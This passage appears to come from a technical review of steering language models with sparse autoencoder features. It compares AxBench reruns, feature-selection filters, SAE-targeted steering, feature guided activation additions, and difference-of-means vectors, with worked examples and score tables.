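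AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks for the concept itself. Arad and colleagues used AxBench's 1,000 concept-feature pairs for the 9B model and dropped those whose features had low output scores.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
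| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold gain compares the last row of the table with the first. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came before any filtering.

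The rerun by Arad and colleagues differed from AxBench in using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, drawing other instructions and choosing steering strengths by a different rule. They suggest that the instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher scores. The scoring method in their appendix may also have raised them. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's three marks and then averages the results, while Arad and colleagues describe averaging each mark over a concept's responses before taking the harmonic mean. Two responses marked 2, 2, 2 and 0, 2, 2 score 1 on AxBench but 1.5 by the second method, because their average marks are 1, 2 and 2. Averaging the marks first can never produce a lower score than AxBench's method, and it removes much of the penalty for inconsistent steering.

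These differences affect the comparison with other methods, because Arad and colleagues took all the competing scores from Wu and colleagues. At layer 31, they rank the filtered SAE (0.470) above ReFT-r1 (0.401), but the SAE scored 0.387 in their rerun even without filtering. At layer 20, they report that the filtered SAE achieves 90.7% of the best method's performance, but that figure is relative to LoRA's 0.602, and both ReFT-r1 (0.630) and LoReFT (0.777) scored higher than LoRA.

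When the filter removes a feature, it also removes the concept. It doesn't search for a better feature, so someone who wants to steer towards that concept has none to use. The filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all 500.

### Attempts to repeat the gain

Liu and colleagues applied the output-score filter to 500 AxBench pairs from layer 20 of the 2B model, using AxBench's scoring rules, and did not see the gain. They plotted the average steering score against coverage, the share of pairs that a filter keeps, and compared the areas under the curves. Their own filter uses a language model to judge, from descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs, whether the feature will steer well. Its area was 23.2% larger than with no filter and 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter. By those figures, the output-score filter's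 area was about 6% smaller than with no filter.

Liu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, since they used a smaller model, a different judge and different instructions. The rule for choosing the steering strength also affected the score. On the same generated texts, Arad and colleagues' rule gave an average of 0.105, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's rule. Some of that difference is expected, because AxBench picks the strength using the same kind of judge score that it later reports.

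Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, did find a gain on the 2B model. They trained their own SAEs at layer 12 and drew 100 concepts for each SAE. Selecting features by output score raised the average score from 0.133 without selection to 0.233 on the 2B model, and from 0.142 to 0.255 on the 9B model.

They also proposed a selection rule of their own, which did better still, with 0.328 on the 2B model and 0.289 on the 9B model. It amplifies a feature and measures how much this changes the model's confidence in its $k$ likeliest next tokens:

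$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j.$$

The rule ranks features by how much $C_k$ changes, in either direction, whether or not the change is related to the concept. Its success suggests that many of the failures on AxBench came from features that barely affect the output, rather than from features that promote the wrong thing. The size of the gain is less certain, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of high-ranking features and kept the group that steered best for each SAE, which may have inflated the reported scores.

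### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as the selection rule. AxBench used labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features with descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network whose users tag their posts by topic. The forums cover subjects from cooking and sports to law and physics.

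Their pipeline treats each feature as a simple detector. For every post, it computes the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the feature predicts that the post has the tag. The pipeline then compares the predictions with the real tags and counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The match between a feature and a tag is a calibrated F1 score, for the best of 19 thresholds:

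$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The ordinary F1 score sets $w$ to 1, which makes scores for rare and common tags hard to compare. The calibrated version estimates what the score would be if every tag appeared on the same share of posts, $\pi_0$, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001.

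Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 60 of them along with 20 others. The ordinary F1 score is $120/(120+20+40) = 0.67$. With calibration, $w$ is about 10, so the 20 false positives count as roughly 200 and the score falls to 0.33. The calibrated score favours features that are active throughout posts about a topic and inactive elsewhere. Jørgensen and Hansen think this helps because users often leave out tags for topics that a post mentions only in passing.

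The pipeline excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001. It keeps the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs.

For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the feature at 20 different values and generated answers to 20 instructions at each value. They chose the best value on 15 instructions, scored it on the other five, and repeated this over many splits. They say that, unlike AxBench, they choose a strength for each feature. But Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both describe AxBench as tuning each concept separately, so the improvement may be that 15 instructions give a more reliable choice than AxBench's five.

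### How close the selected features come to LoRA and prompting

Jørgensen and Hansen steered the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma model at layers 17 and 32. They developed the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums and kept layer 17 and the other four forums for testing. Performance varied between forums. Prompting remained better than the features, but on several forums the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model.

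They also steered with 100 random features, using each feature's Neuronpedia label, and got results broadly in line with AxBench. Their changes to the testing procedure therefore don't seem to have raised SAE scores by themselves, which makes their evidence stronger on this point than that of Arad and colleagues.

The features nearly matched prompting on the concept score, so the remaining gap in the overall score must come mainly from fluency and instruction following. This is evidence against the idea that dictionary features give more precise control than prompts, because the features did more damage while adding a similar amount of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

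In one of their examples of the damage, the model was steered with a China feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and it wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide received full marks for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0. In another example, the model was steered with an alcohol feature. It correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

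The judge also made mistakes. It gave a concept score of 0 when a cavalry feature led the model to write about a hungry horse, and again when a Spain feature produced a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students gave some responses higher ratings than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards or against particular methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen then removed parts of the pipeline to see which ones mattered. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference. They also tested less sparse SAEs. Wang and colleagues had found that more interpretable SAEs tended to steer better mainly when few features were active at once, so the SAEs in AxBench might have steered worse because they were less sparse. But the pipeline worked about as well with less sparse SAEs.

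The small effect of the output score is surprising, because without it the pipeline selects features purely by detection, the method that failed for SAE-A. One difference is that SAE-A needed a feature for every concept, while the pipeline keeps only the best matches on a forum. The pipeline also requires a feature to be active on a large share of a post's tokens, which may favour features that represent a whole topic over those that respond to one word. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original Neuronpedia labels, the features their pipeline had selected still steered better than random ones. So part of the gain comes from finding features that steer well, not only from labelling them better.

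The method has worked on one family of models so far. When Jørgensen and Hansen applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

### Choosing concepts after seeing the features

Wu and colleagues fixed their list of concepts first and required each method to steer towards all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline searches the features and tags together and keeps the pairs that fit best, so it tests only concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature. This shows how well an SAE can steer towards the concepts it represents best, but a user usually starts with a concept and needs a way to steer towards it.

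Keeping only the features that steer well can raise the average score a great deal without making any feature steer better. Suppose a method scores 0.5 on one fifth of concepts and 0.08 on the rest. Its average is 0.164, almost exactly what SAE features scored on AxBench. Reporting only the best fifth raises the average to 0.5, but the method still scores 0.08 on the other concepts.

The new concepts also seem easier for every method. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. For example, "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than the Neuronpedia label "filenames in various contexts". Easier labels can't explain the whole improvement, since the features gained more on the concept mark than prompting did.

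Jørgensen and Hansen reran only SAE steering and prompting. They quoted the LoRA and difference-of-means scores from AxBench, where those methods were tested on different concepts at different layers. Both methods might do better on Stack Exchange tags, as prompting did. Arad and colleagues also quoted their baseline scores, so neither paper shows that selected features match LoRA or beat difference-of-means vectors on the same task. Prompting did better than the selected features, and that comparison is sounder because both methods used the same labels and instructions.

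The lack of a comparison with difference-of-means vectors matters most for judging the value of SAEs. These vectors can be computed from the same tagged posts that the pipeline uses to choose features. If they steer as well as the SAE features, the SAE adds nothing for these concepts.

A like-for-like test would fix the concepts before anyone looks at the SAE's features, for instance by drawing tags at random. It would give every method the same training posts, layer, judge and instructions, and the same number of attempts to find a good steering strength. For SAEs, it would use the training posts to choose a feature for each concept, and would either count concepts without a good match as failures or report coverage alongside the score, as Liu and colleagues do. If the test leaves out the SAE's worst concepts, it should also leave out the worst concepts for each of the other methods.

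### Predicting how hard a feature is to steer

A feature that promotes the right concept may still need so much strength that the text becomes incoherent before the steering works. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to use the geometry of the SAE to predict how much strength a feature needs, without running the model. For features related to refusal, they tested strengths up to 20 and defined the required strength as the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

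Their main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. If two directions of length 1 have a similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also moves the activation 2 units along the other. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, their effects add up and steering with the feature takes less strength.

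The table gives the rank correlation between density and required strength for only the features that reached the target. A negative number means that features in denser regions tended to need less strength.

| Model and layer | Features tested | Never reached the target | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 100 | 11% | −0.435 |
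| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0% | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 113 | 13% | about 0 |

At layer 24 of the 2B model, steering produced so much broken text that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis. At other layers, the features that never reached the target could still affect the output. At layer 36 of the 9B model, for example, strong negative steering with them lowered the refusal rate.

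The correlations are useful for ranking candidates but too weak to set a strength. Khan and colleagues used density and two other measures to separate features that needed a strength of at most 3 from the rest, with an AUROC between 0.610 and 0.822. The same measures explained almost none of the variation in the exact strength. The correlation at layer 22 of the 2B model also weakens, from −0.512 to −0.222, when features that never reached the target are included. On Qwen3, density did predict which features failed to reach the target, but in the opposite direction, as the failures tended to be in crowded regions.

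Khan and colleagues found that, on the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the refusal features. So a feature may steer easily because it overlaps with many others, rather than because it isolates one concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, use this overlap when steering with many features at once, by adding close neighbours of the highest-ranked ones.

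The overlap could also make easily steered features less precise, since moving their neighbours may change other behaviour. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects for later work and tested only increases in refusal. Their refusal detector, which searches for set phrases, missed 42.5% of the refusals an independent judge found, so the steering strengths they report are probably too high.

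## SAE-targeted steering vectors

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE feature that is active on the names of months. When they added the feature's decoder direction, the model wrote digits of years rather than about months. They found that the feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

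They chose this example because it is striking, but it isn't the only one. Steering with a feature that was active on the word "say" raised the activity of a feature for "hello". Other features behave as their labels suggest. For example, steering with a wedding feature mostly raised that feature and another for wedding invitations.

Arad and colleagues later dealt with this mismatch by discarding features with low output scores. Chalnev and colleagues instead replaced the feature's own direction with a new steering vector. Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), uses the SAE to measure the effects of many vectors on the model's writing, then computes one that should raise the chosen feature.

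### Measuring the effect of a vector

To measure one vector, Chalnev and colleagues have the model write one set of texts normally and another while they add the vector at layer 12. They then run all the finished texts back through the model up to that layer and read them with the SAE. If $f(x)$ is the list of feature activities for an activation $x$, the effect of the vector is the difference between the two averages, over all texts and tokens:

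$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)].$$

The result has one number for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. It describes the text the model wrote under steering, whose features can be quite different from those the encoder would find in the vector itself. Chalnev and colleagues measured every feature's decoder direction this way, with 896 texts of 32 tokens each.

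The features that the month feature affects most include ones for the number two, the space before a number, the last digit of a year and the third digit of a year after 2000. These effects predict the output much better than the label "months" does. But the most affected feature is active on 45% of all tokens and has no clear pattern. Its average activity rose by 4.58, more than three times as much as any other feature's, so even the measured effects are only partly interpretable.

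In an early experiment on a Gemma 1 model, Chalnev and colleagues also used steering effects to look for features related to a wedding feature. Those with similar decoder directions included features for parents and siblings, while those with similar effects included features for the bride and groom, the venue and newlyweds. The researchers chose the members of each group by hand, so this is only suggestive evidence that effects are a better guide to a feature's meaning than decoder directions.

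### Predicting effects with a linear map

Measuring a single vector takes hundreds of texts, which makes trial and error slow. Chalnev and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map that predicts the effects of any vector $x$ of length 1:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b.$$

The matrix $M$ has one row for each number in the activation and one column for each feature, and $b$ has one number for each feature. They fitted both to the measured effects of 50,000 vectors by minimising the squared prediction error. For variety, they took the decoder directions of a larger SAE (about 65,000 features) trained on the same layer.

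Before measuring the effects of these 50,000 vectors, Chalnev and colleagues adjusted the steering strength of each one until the model's loss rose by 0.5, so all of them worsened the model's predictions by the same amount. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A rise of 0.5 means that this probability typically falls by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

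With the map in hand, the steering vector for a target feature $j$ is

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \lambda\,\frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert},$$

which they then scale to length 1.

The first term comes from $M_j$, the column of $M$ for the target feature. Of all unit vectors, the one along this column has the largest predicted effect on the target. This term does not account for effects on other features.

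The second term counters side effects that occur whatever the steering direction. The map includes $b$ in its prediction for every vector, so $b$ describes how the model's text generally changes when something disturbs the model by that amount. Most entries of $b$ are close to zero. The large ones belong mainly to features that are active on very many tokens, including some that respond to the start-of-text token and one that responds to repeated patterns. $Mb$ is the sum of the columns of $M$, each weighted by its entry in $b$, and gives the direction whose predicted effects align most with $b$. Subtracting it steers the model in the opposite direction, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Chalnev and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ throughout.

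### A small worked case

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has two features, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (0, 1).$$

The target is feature 1. Its column is $(2, 0)$, which becomes $(1, 0)$ at length 1. Since $b$ gives all its weight to feature 2, $Mb$ is the second column, $(1, 1)$, or about $(0.71, 0.71)$ at length 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference is $(0.29, -0.71)$, and scaling it to length 1 gives

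$$s \approx (0.38, -0.92).$$

| Direction | Predicted effect on the target | Predicted effect on the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Column only, $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 2 |
| SAE-TS, $(0.38, -0.92)$ | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The column alone raises both features equally. SAE-TS raises the target about 1.7 times as much as the other feature, but at the same strength it raises the target less than half as much as the column does.

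SAE-TS needs about 2.6 times the strength to match the column's effect on the target. At that strength, the other feature changes by $-0.41$ if $b$ stays fixed, or by 1.2 if $b$ grows in proportion to the strength. Both changes are closer to zero than the change of 2 with the plain column. The real map can't be used to tell which assumption is closer to the truth, because its training data cover only one level of damage.

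### Why the pseudoinverse did worse

The formula may look crude, because the first term ignores every feature except the target. An obvious alternative is to look for a vector that raises the target and leaves all the other features unchanged. No vector can do this exactly, since an activation in Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 numbers and there are 16,384 features to satisfy. The pseudoinverse of $M$ gives the best compromise in the least-squares sense, which points along

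$$(MM^{\top})^{-1} M_j.$$

In the small example, this direction is about $(0.71, -0.71)$, with predicted effects of 1.41 on the target and 1 on the other feature. The remaining effect on the other feature comes entirely from $b$.

On Gemma 2 2B, however, the pseudoinverse vectors steered badly. In the tests described below, they had an average best score of 0.120, compared with 0.360 for SAE-TS. On the Christianity topic, they scored 0.0025.

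Chalnev and colleagues attribute the success of the simple column $M_j$ to how they set the steering strengths. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the 0.5 rise in loss at a low strength, so all its measured effects are small, including the one on the target. The map's input is the vector at length 1, without the strength, so the map learns to predict small effects for directions with many side effects. $M_j$ therefore already favours directions with fewer side effects.

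This explains why the column does well, but not why the pseudoinverse does badly. One likely reason is that the pseudoinverse gives the most weight to directions in which $M$ predicts only small effects. Errors in the fitted map are large compared with the real effects in those directions, so the resulting vector may mostly reflect noise. Chalnev and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Results on nine topics

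Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards one of nine topics as it continued the words "I think". They generated 256 texts of 32 tokens at each of many steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 1 to 10 for how well it met the steering goal and for how coherent it was. The researchers averaged each rating over the texts, rescaled the two averages to between 0 and 1, and multiplied them. The table gives the highest score for each topic across all strengths, along with the results of the same test on the 9B model.

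| Topic | 2B: difference of means | 2B: feature direction | 2B: SAE-TS | 9B: difference of means | 9B: feature direction | 9B: SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.231 |
| Christianity | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.316 | 0.155 | 0.277 |
| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.300 | 0.332 |
| French | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.327 | 0.420 |
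| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 | 0.066 | 0.112 | 0.314 |
| Love | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.337 | 0.116 | 0.271 |
| Praise | 0.133 | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.374 | 0.519 |
| Wanting to die | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.165 | 0.127 |
| Wedding | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 | 0.222 | 0.285 | 0.549 |
| Average | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

The comparison with the feature's decoder direction is cleaner because both methods start from the same feature. On the 2B model, computing a new vector for that feature nearly tripled the average score. So an SAE can contain a useful description of a concept even when its decoder direction steers towards that concept poorly.

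SAE-targeted vectors have a smaller lead over difference-of-means vectors, and it varies more by topic. On the 2B model, two thirds of the lead comes from the London and wedding topics. Neither the difference-of-means vector nor the feature direction made the model mention London, even at high strengths. The difference-of-means vector did slightly better than the SAE-targeted vector on Christianity, and the two were level on conspiracy theories.

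On the 9B model, difference-of-means vectors beat SAE-TS on four of the nine topics and tied on anger. SAE-TS had the higher average because it led by wide margins on London, praise and weddings. The SAE for this model had no feature active only on London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. SAE-TS still beat the other methods on London, though by less than on the 2B model.

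The table above uses the 2B results from the paper's appendix, which differ from those in its main text. In the main text, the difference-of-means baseline averages only 0.123 and beats the other methods on French. Those results are probably out of date, because Chalnev and colleagues acknowledge a bug in their code for this baseline and say they regenerated the results after fixing it. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.220 for the same baseline in a separate run, which supports the appendix figures.

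### How far the scores can be trusted

Unsteered text scored only 0.64 for coherence, which is unsurprising for fragments cut off after 32 tokens. Scores well above 0.7 were therefore unattainable, and a score of 0.54 is only 0.1 below that of unsteered text.

SAE-TS also raised coherence above the unsteered level at moderate strengths, to about 0.71. To find out why, Chalnev and colleagues steered with the second term alone, the vector along $-Mb$. Coherence rose to 0.72, whereas random vectors at first left it unchanged and then lowered it. Perhaps the second term suppresses features that become active when text is breaking down. But it also filled the text with proper nouns, and they suspect that the judge may rate such text as more coherent. An increase from 0.64 to 0.72 would raise the final score by about an eighth, much less than the gap between SAE-TS and the difference of means.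 Still, subtracting $Mb$ from the difference-of-means vectors too would have shown how much of the lead comes from the second term.

Averaging the ratings before combining them can also hide failures in individual texts, as in the AxBench rerun by Arad and colleagues, so all the methods may look better than they are.

The main claim for SAE-TS is that it steers precisely, but these tests check for side effects only by measuring coherence. They did not give the steered model any other tasks, which would have been hard with a base model that has not learned to follow instructions. The tests cover short texts, and mostly topics and tones rather than values or behaviour such as honesty or refusal. The results were qualitatively similar when the texts began with "Surprisingly" instead of "I think".

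The comparison also had no prompting baseline. Base models are awkward to instruct, but the tests could easily have included a few sentences about London at the start of the text. The comparison came out before AxBench, so it also lacks the trained vectors that did best there among single-layer methods. The tests don't show whether SAE-TS would close any of the gap to prompting.

### Features missing from the dictionary

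SAE-TS can only target features in the SAE used to measure the effects. A rare concept may have no feature of its own there, and a broad one may be split among several. To get around this, Chalnev and colleagues developed rotation steering. They compute the single rotation that best maps the features' decoder directions onto the columns of $M$. They can then apply this rotation to the decoder direction of a feature from any other SAE on the same layer, and subtract the $Mb$ term as before.

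Rotation steering averaged 0.312 on the 2B model, below SAE-TS but well above the difference of means. It beat SAE-TS on conspiracy theories and French but failed on Christianity, scoring 0.087. The relation between decoder directions and good steering directions therefore seems partly the same across features, but not enough to replace measuring each feature individually.

### Feature guided activation additions

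Soo and colleagues extended the method from one feature to several and removed the need to choose them by hand. Their version, feature guided activation additions (FGAA), starts from texts with and without a concept, as a difference-of-means vector does. For the two topics whose lists they print, each set has ten short examples. They run the examples through the SAE and subtract one set's average feature activations from the other's.

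They then clean up the result. They remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, because such features can dominate the difference without having much to do with the concept. They also remove features that are most active on the token marking the start of a text. Of the remaining features, they keep the few with the largest positive differences. This leaves a list of target activities $t$, and the steering vector is

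$$v = \frac{Mt}{\lVert Mt \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}.$$

If $t$ contains a single feature, this is the SAE-TS formula with $\lambda = 1$.

Soo and colleagues at first also kept features with large negative differences, to suppress them, but this often made steering worse. They argue that the features for praise tend to be related, while those of text without praise range from crime to humour. Suppressing all of these may remove features that ordinary writing needs.

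They reran the other three methods on the same nine topics, using Chalnev and colleagues' effect maps and evaluation method. The average scores were close to the originals.

| Method | 2B, Chalnev and colleagues | 2B, Soo and colleagues | 9B, Chalnev and colleagues | 9B, Soo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| Feature direction | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
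| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | – | 0.470 | – | 0.398 |

This shows that another team can reproduce the scores, but it says little about other topics, judges or maps.

FGAA was the best method on eight of the nine topics on the 2B model, with SAE-TS ahead only on London. On the 9B model, FGAA was best on four topics and difference-of-means vectors were best on three. More than half of FGAA's average lead over SAE-TS there comes from a single topic, love. FGAA also had an advantage in tuning. Soo and colleagues tried keeping between one and eight features for each topic and used the number that worked best, whereas SAE-TS used a single hand-picked feature.

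Soo and colleagues say the list of target features makes steering more interpretable, because users can read what they are steering towards beforehand. The lists only partly match the intended concepts. For love, the top feature is labelled "Instances and expressions of love", but the first ten also include features for conjunctions and forms of the verb "to be". For praise, the feature with the largest difference is labelled "Sentence starters and transitional phrases". FGAA keeps the features with the largest differences, so this one is in the praise vector however short the list is. Soo and colleagues did not test whether the labels predict what each feature contributes to the output.

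Soo and colleagues also tested how steering affects the 2B model's general ability. On small samples from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two collections of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, all four methods left accuracy near its normal level at strengths below about 50. Accuracy fell sharply between 50 and 150. The best strength on this model was 80 for the love vector and 100 for London with SAE-TS, so at least some of the highest topic scores come from a range in which steering was already making the model worse at other tasks. The decline looked similar for every method, which doesn't suggest that vectors built through the SAE do less harm to general ability. However, the test compared the methods at equal strengths, not at strengths that had equal effects on the topic.

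### Later tests of the method and its premise

No other team seems to have tested SAE-TS or FGAA with its own topics, judge and effect map. Collecting the data for an effect map takes a long time, and each layer needs a separate map. When Soo and colleagues did their work, maps were publicly available only for layer 12 of the two Gemma models.

Later papers tend to cite the two methods without running them. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility but does not include either method among its seven baselines, though doing so would have filled one of the gaps.

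Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, pursues the same goal with less computation, estimating a vector's effects by passing it through the SAE's encoder instead of generating steered text. For the month feature, such an estimate would most likely predict more months, but the measured effect was more years. The approach can still work for other targets. Morise steered the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma model to ask particular kinds of question, such as those about causes or alternatives, and steering scored higher than a prompt on five of seven kinds. This is weak evidence against prompting, because Morise could choose among many strengths for the vectors but not for the prompt.

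SAE-TS assumes that a linear map can predict side effects well enough to avoid them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption indirectly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models with difference-of-means vectors for about 50 behaviours each and had a judge model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average.

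The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. It could hardly have explained much more, because similarity is symmetric and the effects often are not. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This favours measuring effects, as SAE-TS does, over comparing directions.

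Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the effects with their own linear map, fitted only on unsteered text. The map predicts how a change at the steered layer affects a later layer, where linear probes measure the behaviours. Among the largest predicted side effects, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

The map that Ong and colleagues fitted was less accurate at ranking side effects. For vectors not used to fit it, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39. Predicting the average effect for every vector, much as $b$ does in SAE-TS, gave 0.15 to 0.26, while repeating the measurement gave 0.83 to 0.91. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar vector gave 0.47 to 0.52, so data from steered text seem to help a good deal. SAE-TS has such data for 50,000 vectors and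 may predict better than Ong and colleagues' map, but Chalnev and colleagues report no comparable accuracy for theirs.

Predictions of how SAE features themselves will steer a model are also uneven. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tested whether measures taken from an SAE can identify, before any steering, the features with the fewest side effects relative to the change they produce. The results were clearest on a Llama model, while the measures helped only slightly on Gemma, the model family used for all the SAE-TS and FGAA results.

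## Difference-of-means vectors built from dictionary features

SAE-TS and FGAA need an effect map for each layer, but another kind of hybrid method needs only an SAE and labelled examples from two classes. It runs the examples through the SAE, finds the features whose average activity differs between the classes, and combines their decoder directions into one steering vector.

An ordinary difference-of-means vector, often called a dense vector, captures accidental differences between the two sets of examples as well as the intended one. Using an SAE is meant to filter out some of these accidental differences, since individual features can be left out of the vector.

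### What the dictionary can change

For each feature $i$, let $\delta_i$ be its mean activity on the examples with the concept minus its mean activity on the examples without it. If $S$ is the set of features to keep, the steering vector is

$$v_S = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i d_i.$$

Soo and colleagues start from the same differences in FGAA, but convert them into a vector with the effect map instead of the decoder.

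Every activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error, $x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$. Averaging this over each set of examples and subtracting one average from the other removes $b$, which is the same in both. With $\bar{e}^+$ and $\bar{e}^-$ for the average errors, what remains is

$$v = \sum_i \delta_i d_i + (\bar{e}^+ - \bar{e}^-).$$

The left side is the ordinary difference-of-means vector. Keeping every feature and the error gives back exactly that vector, even if the SAE is badly trained, because the error contains whatever the features miss. Any gain has to come from discarding some of these terms or changing their weights.

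Suppose the examples about weddings are also more formal than the others, with $\delta = 2$ for a wedding feature and $\delta = 3$ for a formality feature. Many other features show small differences due to chance. A rule that keeps only large, consistent differences removes those, but it keeps the formality feature, which separates the two sets of texts as well as the wedding feature does. Someone could read the formality feature's label and remove the feature by hand, which is harder to do with a dense vector, but the selection rules below are automatic and don't use labels.

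The algebra also helps explain a result in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which builds vectors for 21 languages from differences in mean feature activity, without selecting among the features. On Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on multilingual text gave better control over the output language than SAEs trained only on English. If steering simply adds the decoded vector, two SAEs can give different vectors only because their reconstruction errors differ. The English-only SAEs may therefore have done worse because they reconstruct other languages poorly. The main results do not include a comparison with dense vectors.

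### Why a finished vector should not go through the encoder

Passing an already computed dense vector through the SAE's encoder gives a misleading picture of which features the vector contains, although this method would be simpler. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why. They mainly studied a CAA vector for corrigibility, built from 340 pairs of prompts for the instruction-tuned 2B Gemma model, and found the same problems with other behaviours.

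One problem is that a steering vector is unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. Activations have a large component that is nearly the same for every text, and the encoder learns offsets that cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this component, but the encoder still adds the offsets.

Suppose a feature has an offset of 86, so that its activity is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + 86)$. On ordinary text, $w \cdot x$ is about $-86$ and the feature is inactive. If $w \cdot x$ is $-82$ on the examples with the concept and $-86$ on the others, the activities are 4 and 0, a difference of 4. But if we subtract the inputs first and encode their difference $v$, then $w \cdot v$ is 4 and the encoder outputs $4 + 86 = 90$. If the two classes are swapped, the difference in activity is $-4$, but the encoder outputs 82.

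Mayne and colleagues showed how much this matters by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The most active feature had an activity of 89.06 for the zeros and 95.04 for the corrigibility vector, and four of the five most active features were the same for both. Scaling the steering vector up to the usual length of an activation doesn't solve the problem, because scaling can't restore the missing component.

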